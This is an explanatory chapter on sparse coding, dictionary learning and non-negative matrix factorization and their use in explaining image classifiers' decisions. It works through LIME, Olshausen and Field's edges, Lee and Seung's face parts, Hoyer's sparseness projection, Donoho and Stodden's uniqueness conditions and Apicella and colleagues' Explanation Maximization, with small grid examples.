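# Sparse coding and dictionary learning for finding the image parts behind a classifier's decision

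## Writing an image as a sum of a few learned patterns

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a score for each possible label. If it labels a photograph "boot", someone relying on that label may want to know which parts of the picture led to it, such as the heel, the shaft, the sole or something unrelated in the background. Sparse coding and dictionary learning offer one way to answer this. Sparse coding writes an image as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a fixed set, and dictionary learning finds that set by fitting it to many example images. If some of the patterns look like heels and soles, they can be used to explain the classifier's decision in terms of those parts.

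Sparse coding and dictionary learning existed before they were used to explain classifiers. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) traces them to statisticians who wanted models with few variables and engineers who wanted compact descriptions of signals. The idea of learning the patterns from data came from neuroscience in the 1990s. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) continues this history to sparse autoencoders, small networks that similarly break down the internal activity of much larger networks into a few learned patterns.

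### Heatmaps and superpixels

The usual visual explanation of a classifier's decision is a heatmap, a colour overlay that shows how much each region of the image mattered. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes heatmaps as the most common way of presenting importance by region. One standard method colours each pixel by how much the classifier's score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

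On the boot, the map might highlight the lower back corner. Most viewers would supply the name "heel" themselves, because the map holds only one number per pixel. The same highlight could reflect the heel's height, its dark colour, the angle where it meets the sole, or the shadow under it. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) argues that pixel-importance methods struggle to connect pixels with meaningful concepts, and *SketchXplain* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Both works propose a replacement, so they have an interest in making this criticism, but it is hard to dispute. There are also doubts about whether the maps are right. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the classifier's own parameters.

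LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), works in larger units. It first cuts the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, by default using the Quick-Shift segmentation algorithm (*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, 2019). It then makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which superpixels are still visible. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, and only a set number of superpixels can receive a non-zero weight (ten in the 2016 paper's example with Google's Inception network). These weights form the explanation, which is *black-box* because LIME needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and *local* because it describes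 the classifier's behaviour around one particular image.

A superpixel is a piece of something, but each image is segmented separately, so superpixel 14 of one boot photograph has no counterpart in the next. When LIME explains a text classifier, its units are words, which recur across documents. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and the word "Posting" appeared as evidence. They could then count the word across the training examples, and found that it appeared in 22% of them and that 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but it was relying on an accidental pattern in the data. The same count can't be done for a superpixel because it occurs in only one image.

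Each superpixel is also either visible or greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that superpixels cannot explain why a model would label sepia-toned pictures "retro", since the tone covers the whole image. A vocabulary for images would need units that recur across pictures and can be present in varying degrees.

### The sparse coding problem

Write the image as a list of $m$ numbers, one per pixel, and call the list $x$; a 28 by 28 greyscale picture has $m = 784$. An *atom* is another list of the same length, so an atom can itself be displayed as a picture. The *dictionary* $V$ is a matrix whose columns are the $p$ atoms $v_1, \dots, v_p$. A *code* $h$ is a list of $p$ weights, or *coefficients*, one for each atom, and the reconstruction of the image is

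$$Vh = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_p v_p .$$

The *residual*, $x - Vh$, is the part of the image that the reconstruction misses. A code is *sparse* if most of its coefficients are zero, and an atom is sparse if few of its pixels are nonzero. One kind of sparsity does not imply the other. For example, a sparse code can use just two atoms that each cover the entire image.

Sparse coding takes $x$ and $V$ as given and looks for the code with the smallest squared error among those that use at most $k$ atoms:

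$$\min_h \; \|x - Vh\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|h\|_0 \le k ,$$

where $\|h\|_0$ counts the non-zero coefficients. Without the limit, an ordinary least-squares fit will typically give every atom some weight, often with large positive and negative contributions that cancel. That may be a perfectly good reconstruction, but nobody can read a sum of 200 terms as an account of what is in a picture.

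Limiting the number of atoms makes the problem hard. Choosing 10 atoms out of 200 by trying every combination would require about $2 \times 10^{16}$ trials. For general dictionaries the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. There are two common ways to avoid this difficulty.

The first replaces the count with the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, the L1 norm $\|h\|_1$:

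$$\min_h \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Vh\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1 .$$

This version is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Mairal and colleagues explain why it produces zeros by treating the penalty as a force. Take a single atom of length one whose match with the image is $\beta$ (the inner product, found by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results). The L1 penalty pulls the coefficient towards zero with constant strength $\lambda$, however small the coefficient already is, so a match weaker than $\lambda$ ends at exactly zero and a stronger one ends at $|\beta| - \lambda$, with its sign kept. A penalty on the square of the coefficient pulls less as the coefficient shrinks and gives $\beta/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only when $\beta$ is zero. The L1 penalty also makes the surviving coefficients too small. A larger $\lambda$ generally means fewer atoms, though this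 can fail when atoms overlap.

The other way round is to keep the count and settle for an approximate answer. *Matching pursuit*, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993, builds the code greedily. It requires atoms of length one, since otherwise a long atom would win merely by being long. The steps are:

1. Set every coefficient to zero, so that the residual is the image itself.
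2. Take the inner product of each atom with the residual, and select the atom for which it is largest in absolute value.
3. Add that inner product to the selected atom's coefficient.
4. Recompute the residual. Stop if $k$ coefficients are non-zero or the squared error is small enough; otherwise return to step 2.

The error never rises from one round to the next. However, the procedure leaves the other coefficients unchanged when it adds a new atom, so it may have to select the same atom many times to correct an early overestimate. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* avoids this by refitting all the non-zero coefficients together after each selection. Each round takes more computation, but the algorithm finishes in a finite number of rounds and usually gives a better approximation.

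### Learning the dictionary

All of this presupposes a dictionary. For a long time engineers designed theirs by hand, wavelets being the best-known family. Dictionary learning starts instead from a collection of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and looks for the atoms and the codes at once:

$$\min_{V,\,h_1,\dots,h_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - V h_i\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|h_i\|_0 \le k, \;\; \|v_j\|_2 \le 1 .$$

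The bound on atom length matters most in the L1 version. Without it, doubling an atom and halving its coefficients would lower the penalty without changing any reconstruction, and this could be repeated indefinitely.

Nobody knows how to solve the joint problem outright in general, but each half is manageable. Finding the codes with the atoms fixed is ordinary sparse coding, done one image at a time, and finding the atoms with the codes fixed is a least-squares fit. Most algorithms therefore alternate between coding all the images and adjusting the atoms. In general, this is only known to settle at a point where small changes bring no improvement, which may not be the best dictionary. Mairal and colleagues nonetheless find the alternation very reliable in practice, though they say this is a subjective judgement.

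K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, is among the most popular algorithms of this type. Its coding half is standard, for example orthogonal matching pursuit with at most $k$ atoms per image. Its other half updates the atoms one at a time. For atom $v_j$, K-SVD

- collects the images whose codes currently use $v_j$;
- subtracts from each of them the contributions of all the other atoms, which leaves the portion that $v_j$ has to account for;
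- finds the single pattern, and the one weight per image, that together fit these leftovers best;
- puts the pattern in place of $v_j$ and the weights in place of its old coefficients.

The third step puts the leftovers in the columns of a matrix $E_j$ and finds the unit-length pattern $v$ and list of weights $w$ that minimize $\|E_j - v\,w^\top\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the difference. A singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard factorization the algorithm is named after, solves this exactly. The calculation includes only images that already used the atom, so no code gains a non-zero coefficient during the update.

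Other methods keep the alternation and change the constraints; non-negative matrix factorization, for instance, forbids negative numbers in both atoms and codes.

### What the first learned dictionary contained

Bruno Olshausen and David Field ran the founding experiment in 1996 and reported it in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They wanted to know why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to small, oriented bars of light and dark, and they suspected that sparse coding of natural scenes would be enough to produce this preference. They cut 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They then trained 192 randomly initialized atoms on about 400,000 patch presentations, minimizing the sum of squared error and a smooth penalty on active coefficients.

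The learned atoms were mostly short edges and bars. Each occupied a small region of the patch and responded to detail at a particular orientation and scale, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Principal component analysis, which looks for uncorrelated directions of greatest variance and has no preference for sparse codes, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images made by adding up a few known patterns, and it recovered those patterns.

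Learning with a sparsity penalty finds structure that nobody put in by hand. But an oriented edge is only a fragment of contour that might come from the boot's heel, a twig or a window frame, so saying that a classifier relied on it tells a person very little. A patch 16 pixels wide in a photograph 512 pixels wide seldom contains a nameable piece of an object, and the cost function does not reward finding one. Many of the atoms are also shifted copies of one another. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) attributes this to treating every patch independently, so that the same edge in two positions needs two atoms.

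### Rows and columns on a 3 by 3 grid

A small example shows the whole calculation. Take pictures of nine pixels and a dictionary of six atoms: the three full rows $r_1, r_2, r_3$, from top to bottom, and the three full columns $c_1, c_2, c_3$, from left to right. Each atom has the value 1 on its three pixels and 0 elsewhere. The image to encode is a T with a heavy bar and a faint stem:

$$x = 3r_1 + 1c_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

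With the atoms in the order $r_1, r_2, r_3, c_1, c_2, c_3$, its code is $h = (3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$. The reconstruction $Vh$ equals $x$, so the residual is zero. The pixel at the top centre has the value 4 because both atoms pass through it, with 3 coming from the bar and 1 from the stem. A code can divide the pixel's value between the two atoms, whereas a heatmap can give the pixel only one number and a superpixel segmentation has to assign it to one piece or the other.

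Matching pursuit has to find this code from the pixels alone. The inner products of $x$ with the six atoms are 10, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 3, so it selects $r_1$. (All six atoms have length $\sqrt{3}$, so rescaling them to length one would not alter the choice. For the unscaled atoms, the coefficient is the inner product divided by 3.) The coefficient of $r_1$ becomes $10/3$, and the residual is

$$x - \tfrac{10}{3} r_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac13 & \tfrac23 & -\tfrac13 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

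The first step reduces the squared error from 36 to $8/3$, but it gives the bar more than its true weight of 3 because it counts some of the stem's light as part of the bar. The stem now stands out in the residual, so the second step selects $c_2$ with coefficient $8/9$. If plain matching pursuit continues until the error is small, it returns to $r_1$ and lowers its weight to about 3.04, then returns to $c_2$, and the weights keep approaching 3 and 1 without reaching them exactly. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits both weights as soon as it has selected $c_2$, and gets exactly 3 and 1 after two steps. The L1 version chooses the same two atoms but shrinks their weights. With $\lambda = 1$ and the atoms left unscaled, the weights are 2.75 and 0.75, and at $\lambda = 4$ the stem's weight is zero.

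Sparsity matters here because many codes reproduce the T exactly. The three rows add up to the same all-white picture as the three columns, so adding some amount of every row and subtracting the same amount of every column leaves the image unchanged. Among the exact codes, the one with the smallest sum of squares is $(\tfrac83, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac43, \tfrac13)$. It uses all six atoms, four of which are not needed to describe a T. Only one exact code, $(3,0,0,0,1,0)$, uses just two atoms, though the sparsest code is not unique for every dictionary.

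K-SVD could learn the stem from this image and a second one, an upside-down T equal to $1r_3 + 2c_2$. Suppose the dictionary already has good rows but a misshapen atom where $c_2$ should be, and, for simplicity, that the row weights are already right. Subtracting the weighted rows leaves $1c_2$ from the first image and $2c_2$ from the second. Both remainders are multiples of the middle column, so that column is the best single pattern, with weights in the ratio 1 to 2.

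The atoms in this example are parts only because we chose them to be rows and columns. If the dictionary also contained the whole T as a seventh atom, matching pursuit would choose it first (its inner product at unit length is 6, against 5.77 for the bar) and stop there, with one non-zero coefficient and no error. That code is sparser than the right one but doesn't separate the T into its bar and stem. A learned dictionary avoids this only to the extent that it has too few atoms to store the training images whole and must reuse atoms across images.

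The code also contains no information about the classifier, because the sparse coding problem doesn't refer to one. A classifier whose score is the value of the bottom centre pixel gives the T a score of 1. Removing the bar leaves the score at 1, while removing the stem lowers it to 0. A second classifier, which adds up the top row, gives the T a score of 10. This falls to 1 without the bar and to 9 without the stem. The code is the same for both classifiers, and the bar's coefficient is three times the stem's even though the bar has no effect on the first classifier's score. The *influence* of an atom, meaning how far the classifier's output changes when the atom's contribution changes, must therefore be measured separately. Without this measurement, we can't tell whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what the classifier used.

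Explaining a decision with atoms therefore requires checking whether the atoms are parts, meaning localized pieces of the image that a person would recognize and name, and whether they influence the decision.

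## Face images: when non-negative factorization finds parts

Olshausen and Field's dictionary consisted of edges, which are too small to name. In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung learned a dictionary from photographs of faces and got atoms that looked like mouths, noses and eyes. They used *non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF), a form of dictionary learning in which neither the atoms nor the coefficients may be negative. Much of the hope that people can read learned atoms as parts comes from this experiment.

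Lee and Seung fitted 49 atoms to 2,429 frontal views of faces, using vector quantization, principal component analysis and NMF. The faces were aligned by hand on a grid of 19 by 19 pixels, so each is a list of 361 numbers. Vector quantization allows each face only one atom, so every atom has to be a complete face that stands for a group of similar ones. Principal component analysis allows both positive and negative weights. Its atoms also covered the whole face, some of them looking like distorted portraits, and each face was a sum of all 49 in which large contributions cancelled. The NMF atoms covered only small areas. They included several versions of the mouth, the nose and other features, in different places or shapes, and each face used only some of them. Many entries of both the atoms and the codes were zero, although the objective had no term favoring zeros.

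NMF gives up some reconstruction accuracy to find parts. Principal component analysis gives the smallest squared error possible for a given number of atoms (Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan, 2025, *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*).

### The objective and the updates

Put the images in the columns of a matrix $X$ and their codes in the columns of $H$. NMF then solves

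$$\min_{V,\,H} \; \|X - VH\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V \ge 0, \;\; H \ge 0 .$$

The data must also be non-negative. Pixel brightness meets this condition, as do the activations of many network layers, which later methods factorize in the same way. For the faces, Lee and Seung maximized a likelihood that treats each pixel as a noisy count, but they reported similar atoms when minimizing squared error.

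Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a simple pair of updates for the squared-error version:

$$H_{ai} \leftarrow H_{ai}\,\frac{(V^\top X)_{ai}}{(V^\top V H)_{ai}}, \qquad V_{ja} \leftarrow V_{ja}\,\frac{(X H^\top)_{ja}}{(V H H^\top)_{ja}} .$$

Here $H_{ai}$ is the coefficient of atom $a$ in image $i$, and $V_{ja}$ is the value of atom $a$ at pixel $j$. In the first update, the numerator is the inner product of the atom with the image, and the denominator is its inner product with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction is too dim where the atom is bright, the ratio exceeds 1 and the coefficient grows. If it is too bright there, the coefficient shrinks. Multiplying by a non-negative ratio can never make a number negative, so the constraint takes care of itself. (An entry that reaches zero stays there, which is why the algorithm starts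 from random positive values.)

The rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each coefficient. An ordinary gradient step would add $\eta\,[(V^\top X)_{ai} - (V^\top V H)_{ai}]$ to the coefficient, and choosing $\eta = H_{ai}/(V^\top V H)_{ai}$ turns the sum into the ratio above. Steps this large could overshoot, but Lee and Seung showed that they don't by constructing a simpler function that equals the error at the current code and is never below it elsewhere. The update moves to the minimum of that function, so the error cannot rise. As with other dictionary learning, though, the result may be only a local minimum, and two random starts may end with different atoms.

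### Why a ban on subtraction favours small atoms

Many codes reproduce the T on the 3 by 3 grid exactly, but only one has no negative weights. Each of the four black pixels has a value of zero, which is the sum of one row weight and one column weight. If neither weight can be negative, both must be zero. This eliminates the two lower rows and the two outer columns, leaving a weight of 3 on the bar and 1 on the stem without any sparsity penalty. The multiplicative update moves toward this code from the first step. Starting from a weight of 1 on all six atoms, one step gives 1.67, 0.17 and 0.17 for the rows and 0.5, 1 and 0.5 for the columns.

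Atoms can only add brightness, so an atom that brightens a pixel cannot be used in an image where that pixel is black. This constraint also affects which atoms are learned. An atom showing a whole face with bright, bared teeth is useless for a face with closed lips, because no other atom can remove the teeth. An atom restricted to pixels that brighten together can be reused in many faces, and with 49 atoms for 2,429 faces, reuse lowers the error.

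Non-negativity favours parts but does not guarantee them. The whole-face prototypes of vector quantization and their codes contain no negative numbers, so they also satisfy NMF's constraints. The argument also depends on black pixels. If we add 1 to every pixel of the T, as a grey background would, the row weights $(4-s,\,1-s,\,1-s)$ and column weights $(s,\,1+s,\,s)$ reproduce the picture for every $s$ between 0 and 1. Lee and Seung did not expect NMF to find parts in pictures taken from very different viewpoints or of highly articulated objects, and they did not consider non-negativity sufficient on its own.

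### Whole-face atoms, and a way to force small ones

Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, repeated the experiment on Lee and Seung's images and also got local atoms. On the ORL faces, however, plain NMF produced atoms that covered the whole face, as Stan Li and colleagues had found earlier. Li's group mainly blamed the poorer alignment of the ORL faces. If the mouth sits in a different place in each picture, no fixed set of pixels brightens with it.

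Hoyer's remedy was to make sparseness a setting. For a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, define

$$\text{sparseness}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $\|x\|_2$ is the ordinary length. A 19 by 19 atom has $n = 361$ and $\sqrt{n} = 19$. If one pixel is lit, the two norms are equal, their ratio is 1, and the sparseness is $(19-1)/18 = 1$. If all 361 pixels have the same brightness $b$, the norms are $361b$ and $19b$, the ratio is 19, and the sparseness is 0. An atom with $k$ equally bright pixels has a ratio of $\sqrt{k}$, so a sparseness of 0.5 corresponds to 100 lit pixels and 0.8 to about 21. The formula ignores where the pixels are. Twenty-one pixels scattered like confetti get the same score as 21 pixels forming a mouth.

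Hoyer's algorithm alternates between a small gradient step, which lowers the error, and a projection, which restores the chosen sparseness. The projection keeps the atom's length $\|x\|_2$ and works out which sum $\|x\|_1$ would give the desired value. It then looks for the nearest non-negative list with that length and that sum:

1. Add the same constant to every entry so that the entries have the required sum.
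2. Move the list directly away from the point where all entries are equal, until it has the required length.
3. If no entry is negative, stop.
4. Otherwise set the negative entries to zero for good, subtract a constant from the others to restore the sum, and go back to step 2 with the remaining entries.

The four-pixel atom $(4, 2, 2, 1)$ has length 5 and sparseness 0.2. Raising its sparseness to 0.6 requires reducing its sum from 9 to 7. Step 1 gives $(3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5)$, and step 2 gives about $(4.62, 1.34, 1.34, -0.30)$. The last pixel is negative, so it is set to zero, and the second pass ends at $(4.74, 1.13, 1.13, 0)$. In principle the loop could need as many passes as there are pixels, but in Hoyer's tests with up to 10,000 dimensions it never needed more than ten.

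The same projection can fix the sparseness of the coefficients. Hoyer applies it to each row of $H$, which holds one atom's weights across all the images, so it controls how many images use that atom rather than how many atoms an image uses.

On the ORL faces, raising the atoms' sparseness through 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 turned whole-face atoms into local ones. On Lee and Seung's faces, an atom sparseness of 0.2 gave whole-face atoms. So did a coefficient sparseness of 0.8 without constraining the atoms, because an atom that appears in few images has to account for more of each. For patches of natural scenes, however, constraining the coefficients helped. Plain NMF gave round blobs, while a coefficient sparseness of 0.85 gave oriented edges much like Olshausen and Field's.

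Atoms that are local because the user asked for small ones are weaker evidence about faces than the 1999 atoms seemed to be. *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition* (Spratling, 2006) argues that even the original result relied on a subjective judgment of the atoms. Some roughly match parts of a face, while others are arbitrary groups of pixels that happen to be bright together in many pictures.

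### When the true parts are the only answer

Face images have no known correct set of parts, so nobody can check whether a given atom is the right one for the nose. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden instead used images built from known parts and asked when NMF must recover them.

They treat each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Non-negative images lie in the *positive orthant*, the region where no coordinate is negative. The non-negative combinations of a set of atoms form a cone. In an exact factorization, this cone contains all the images and lies inside the orthant. If there is room to widen or narrow the cone, there are many factorizations and no reason to trust any one of them. The grey background of the T created this room. Uniqueness requires images on the boundary of the orthant,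 meaning images with some black pixels.

Their theorem covers collections that obey three rules. Suppose the pictures show $P$ parts, each of which can take $A$ positions.

- Every image is a sum of parts in particular positions, with non-negative weights.
- Every part in every position has a pixel of its own, which it lights and nothing else does.
- The collection includes all $A^P$ combinations of positions.

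Any exact factorization into $A \cdot P$ atoms then consists of the true parts, up to their order and brightness, whichever algorithm finds it. Roughly, this is because the rules together prevent an atom from mixing parts. Suppose one atom mixed a raised left arm with a lowered right arm. Some image in the collection shows the left arm raised and the right arm elsewhere. In that image, the pixel that belongs only to the lowered right arm is black, so the mixed atom can't contribute. Another atom would have to supply the raised left arm, but a dictionary of exactly $A \cdot P$ atoms has no room for an extra one.

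Donoho and Stodden tested this on the *swimmer*, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images of stick figures. Each figure has a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels, and each limb takes one of four positions, which gives $4^4 = 256$ images. The set does not fully meet the conditions, because the torso never changes. Lee and Seung's code recovered all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in several of the limb atoms.

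The factorization can split the torso among the four limbs in any proportion and still reproduce every picture. Let $\ell_{q,a}$ be limb $q$ in position $a$ and let $t$ be the torso. Choose four non-negative shares $w_1, \dots, w_4$ that add up to 1, and use the atoms $\ell_{q,a} + w_q t$. Every picture contains each limb exactly once, so its four atoms add up to the right limbs and one complete torso. The left arm's atoms can include the whole torso, or each limb's atoms can include a quarter of it, as *Automatic Relevance Determination in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the β-Divergence* (2011) also describes. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) concludes that the swimmer has infinitely many factorizations, and that erasing the torso leaves exactly one.

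An extra atom is not enough to fix this. Sixteen atoms already fit the data perfectly, so keeping the torso separate cannot reduce the error. *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (2013) gives 16 as the minimum, and the shares above show that 16 suffice, although Khalafyan and colleagues count the torso and put the minimum at 17. When they ran NMF with 16 and with 17 atoms, the limbs still divided the torso between them, by amounts that depended on the random seed. Changing the objective can help. *Sum-of-norms regularized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2024) started with 50 atoms and an added penalty, and recovered the torso and the 16 limb positions as 17 separate atoms, with only faint noise in the rest.

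This is a serious defect for explaining a classifier. If a classifier used only the torso, an explanation based on these atoms would attribute the decision to whichever limbs had atoms that included the torso's pixels. Another random seed could produce an explanation based on different limbs, even though the reconstruction would be perfect both times.

Donoho and Stodden's rules are sufficient for a unique factorization but not necessary. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) proves uniqueness under weaker conditions. It also shows that the images don't have to contain black pixels, using a 6 by 6 data matrix that has no zeros but only one factorization into three atoms. The zeros that matter in this example are in the atoms and the codes. Donoho and Stodden's argument against all-positive data used as many atoms as pixels, and it doesn't carry over to every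 smaller dictionary.

More recent work requires the codes to be *sufficiently scattered*, a condition that *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) presents as a relaxation of separability, the rule about private pixels or its counterpart for codes. Loosely, the codes must spread widely enough for their cone to enclose a round cone that touches every wall of the orthant. According to *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026), this condition guarantees that only one exact factorization has codes of maximum volume, or equivalently atoms of minimum volume, provided there is no noise and the number of atoms equals the rank of the data (the number of linearly independent images). The guarantee doesn't cover the swimmer, whose 256 images have rank 13 but need 16 atoms.

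### What photographs would have to satisfy

Lee and Seung's face images were aligned by hand, so they met the alignment requirement. In ordinary photographs, the position, angle and size of the nose vary, and a pixel-based dictionary represents each variant as a separate part.

Even the aligned faces do not meet the requirement that all combinations of parts appear. If the 49 atoms were seven features in seven versions each, a complete collection would need $7^7 = 823{,}543$ faces, but only 2,429 are available. Real features also vary together, as when a smile changes the mouth and the cheeks at once, and the data give NMF no basis for separating features that never occur apart. Every face has a forehead and cheeks in much the same place, so much of the skin, like the swimmer's torso, is present in every image. It is also doubtful that each atom has private pixels, since two versions of a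 mouth overlap.

NMF also handles occlusion poorly, because it adds brightness where parts overlap, while in a photograph the nearer object hides the one behind it. If the T's bar hid its stem, the crossing pixel would be 3 instead of 4, and no non-negative combination of rows and columns would reproduce the picture exactly. Spratling tested this on 8 by 8 images in which each of 16 horizontal and vertical bars appeared with probability 1/8. Plain NMF generally found the bars when their brightness added at crossings, but when their brightness did not add, it missed many and often learned random subsets of a bar's pixels. NMF with Hoyer's constraint on the atoms avoided most of these failures, finding 15.7 of the 16 bars on average from 100 training images.

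The repair depends on the parts being of similar size. Spratling made two of the 16 bars nine pixels wide, left the others at one, and made the vertical bars rarer. No version of NMF then found all the bars reliably, including Hoyer's under any combination of settings. Eyes and hair differ in size by at least that much. Spratling was promoting a rival method, a neural network that found every bar in 18 of 25 trials of this test. On Lee and Seung's faces, the same network learned whole-face prototypes. Spratling takes this as a sign that the small atoms come from NMF's constraints rather than from the faces, which is plausible but hard to settle without knowing what the right parts of a face are.

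Khalafyan and colleagues estimate how many atoms a collection supports by finding the smallest dictionary in which every pixel of every image is relatively brighter in some atom and relatively dimmer in another. They get 26 for the Olivetti faces (the ORL collection) and 30 for UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs. With dictionaries of about these sizes, the atoms changed little with noise or the random seed. An explanation is therefore less likely to change from one run to the next, though a stable atom can still be a blob rather than a recognizable part of a face.

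Images of single digits and garments, centred on a black background, come closer to meeting these requirements than images of faces do. The next case uses NMF atoms learned from such images to explain a classifier.

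## Digits and clothing: explaining a black-box classifier with 200 atoms

*Explaining classification systems using sparse dictionaries* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2019) uses NMF atoms learned from pictures of digits and clothing to explain the decisions of a small neural network. The method, *Explanation Maximization*, starts from a picture and the label that the classifier gave it. It looks for a code that uses few atoms and produces a reconstruction close to the picture, to which the classifier gives the same label with high probability. The five atoms with the largest coefficients form the explanation. *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account and also covers contrastive questions, such as why the classifier called a picture a 4 and not a 9.

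The group, based at the University of Naples Federico II, wanted to avoid two kinds of explanation that leave much of the work to the user: prototypes and heatmaps. If a classifier labels a picture "fox", a common explanation is a prototype, a typical fox image that the picture resembles. The user then has to work out which parts of the two images correspond. A heatmap leaves the user to assemble the parts from pixels, whereas atoms can supply the parts directly.

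### Three roles and an objective

Apicella and colleagues describe three roles. The *Oracle* is the classifier, which can be any system that returns a probability for each class. The *Interrogator* is the person who asks for an explanation, and the *Mediator* is the program that builds it. The Mediator has no access to the Oracle's internal workings, but it can submit new pictures made of atoms and use the probabilities the Oracle returns. Its background knowledge is a dictionary $V$, which it needs before anyone asks for an explanation. The explanations are therefore meant to be black-box and local.

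The search adapts *activation maximization*, a technique that looks for the input that drives a chosen unit of a network as high as possible. Applied to a class, activation maximization gives a single picture of what the network responds to. Explanation Maximization searches over codes instead of pixels, and it keeps the result close to the picture $x$ that needs explaining:

$$\max_{h \ge 0} \; \log \Pr(\hat c \mid Vh) \;-\; \lambda_1 \|Vh - x\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\, S(h) .$$

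Here $\hat c$ is the class that the Oracle assigned to $x$, whether or not it was right, and $S$ is a measure that is larger for sparser codes. The probability term favours pictures that the Oracle also assigns to $\hat c$, and the reconstruction term favours pictures that look like $x$. (The journal version prints a plus sign before $\lambda_1$, which would reward bad reconstructions. The 2019 paper has the minus sign that the method needs.)

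### How the search runs

With the dictionary fixed, the steps for one picture are:

1. Give every atom a random coefficient between 0 and 1.
2. Form the picture $Vh$ and submit it to the classifier.
3. Change the coefficients by gradient ascent, so as to raise the log-probability minus $\lambda_1$ times the squared error.
4. Apply Hoyer's projection to the code, which removes negative coefficients and sets the code's sparseness to $\lambda_2$.
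5. If the objective has changed by less than a small threshold since the last round, lower $\lambda_1$ by 1%. Otherwise raise it by 1%. Then set $\lambda_2 = 1 - \lambda_1$.
6. Return to step 2 until the code settles, then show the five atoms with the largest coefficients and their weighted sum.

Step 3 has no sparsity term because the projection replaces it. Unlike in Hoyer's NMF, the projection here acts on the code of a single image, so it limits how many atoms that image uses. With a dictionary of 25 atoms, a code with five equal coefficients and twenty zeros has a sparseness of 0.69.

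Step 5 adjusts the two weights automatically. While the objective is still changing, the weight on reconstruction increases and the code becomes less sparse. Once the change falls below a threshold, the weights move the other way. However, the published rule sets no upper limit on $\lambda_1$. Starting from $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, seventy increases in a row would take $\lambda_1$ above 1 and make $\lambda_2$ negative, but sparseness cannot be negative. Apicella and colleagues give neither the starting values nor the threshold, so it is hard to tell what balance between the terms produced their examples.

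Gradient ascent is also hard to reconcile with treating the classifier as a black box. The Mediator must compute how the log-probability changes with each coefficient, either by differentiating through the network, which requires access to its internal workings, or by changing each coefficient slightly and querying the classifier again. With 200 atoms, the second method takes about 200 extra queries per step. The group does not report which method it used. Because the classifier makes the objective non-convex, different random starts may end at different codes, but neither paper includes repeated runs on the same picture.

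### The dictionary and the examples

The Oracle was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network often used for recognizing digits. Apicella and colleagues trained it separately on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, shoes and bags. Both datasets consist of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images, and the group used 50,000 from each for training and 10,000 for testing. The network correctly classified 98.86% of the MNIST test images and 91.43% of the Fashion-MNIST test images.

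They built the dictionaries with Hoyer's version of NMF, using 200 atoms. They chose this number after finding that at least 100 principal components were needed to explain more than 95% of the variance in the data. They tried sparseness values between 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the dictionaries that balanced sparseness and reconstruction error well. If all the lit pixels of an atom are equally bright, a sparseness of 0.6 corresponds to 139 lit pixels out of 784, and 0.8 corresponds to 41. They warn that too high a value turns atoms into uninterpretable clouds of points. They also tried a dictionary with a sparseness of 0.1, at which an evenly lit atom would cover 640 pixels. With that dictionary, no coefficient stood out from the rest, so there was no good way to select atoms for an explanation.

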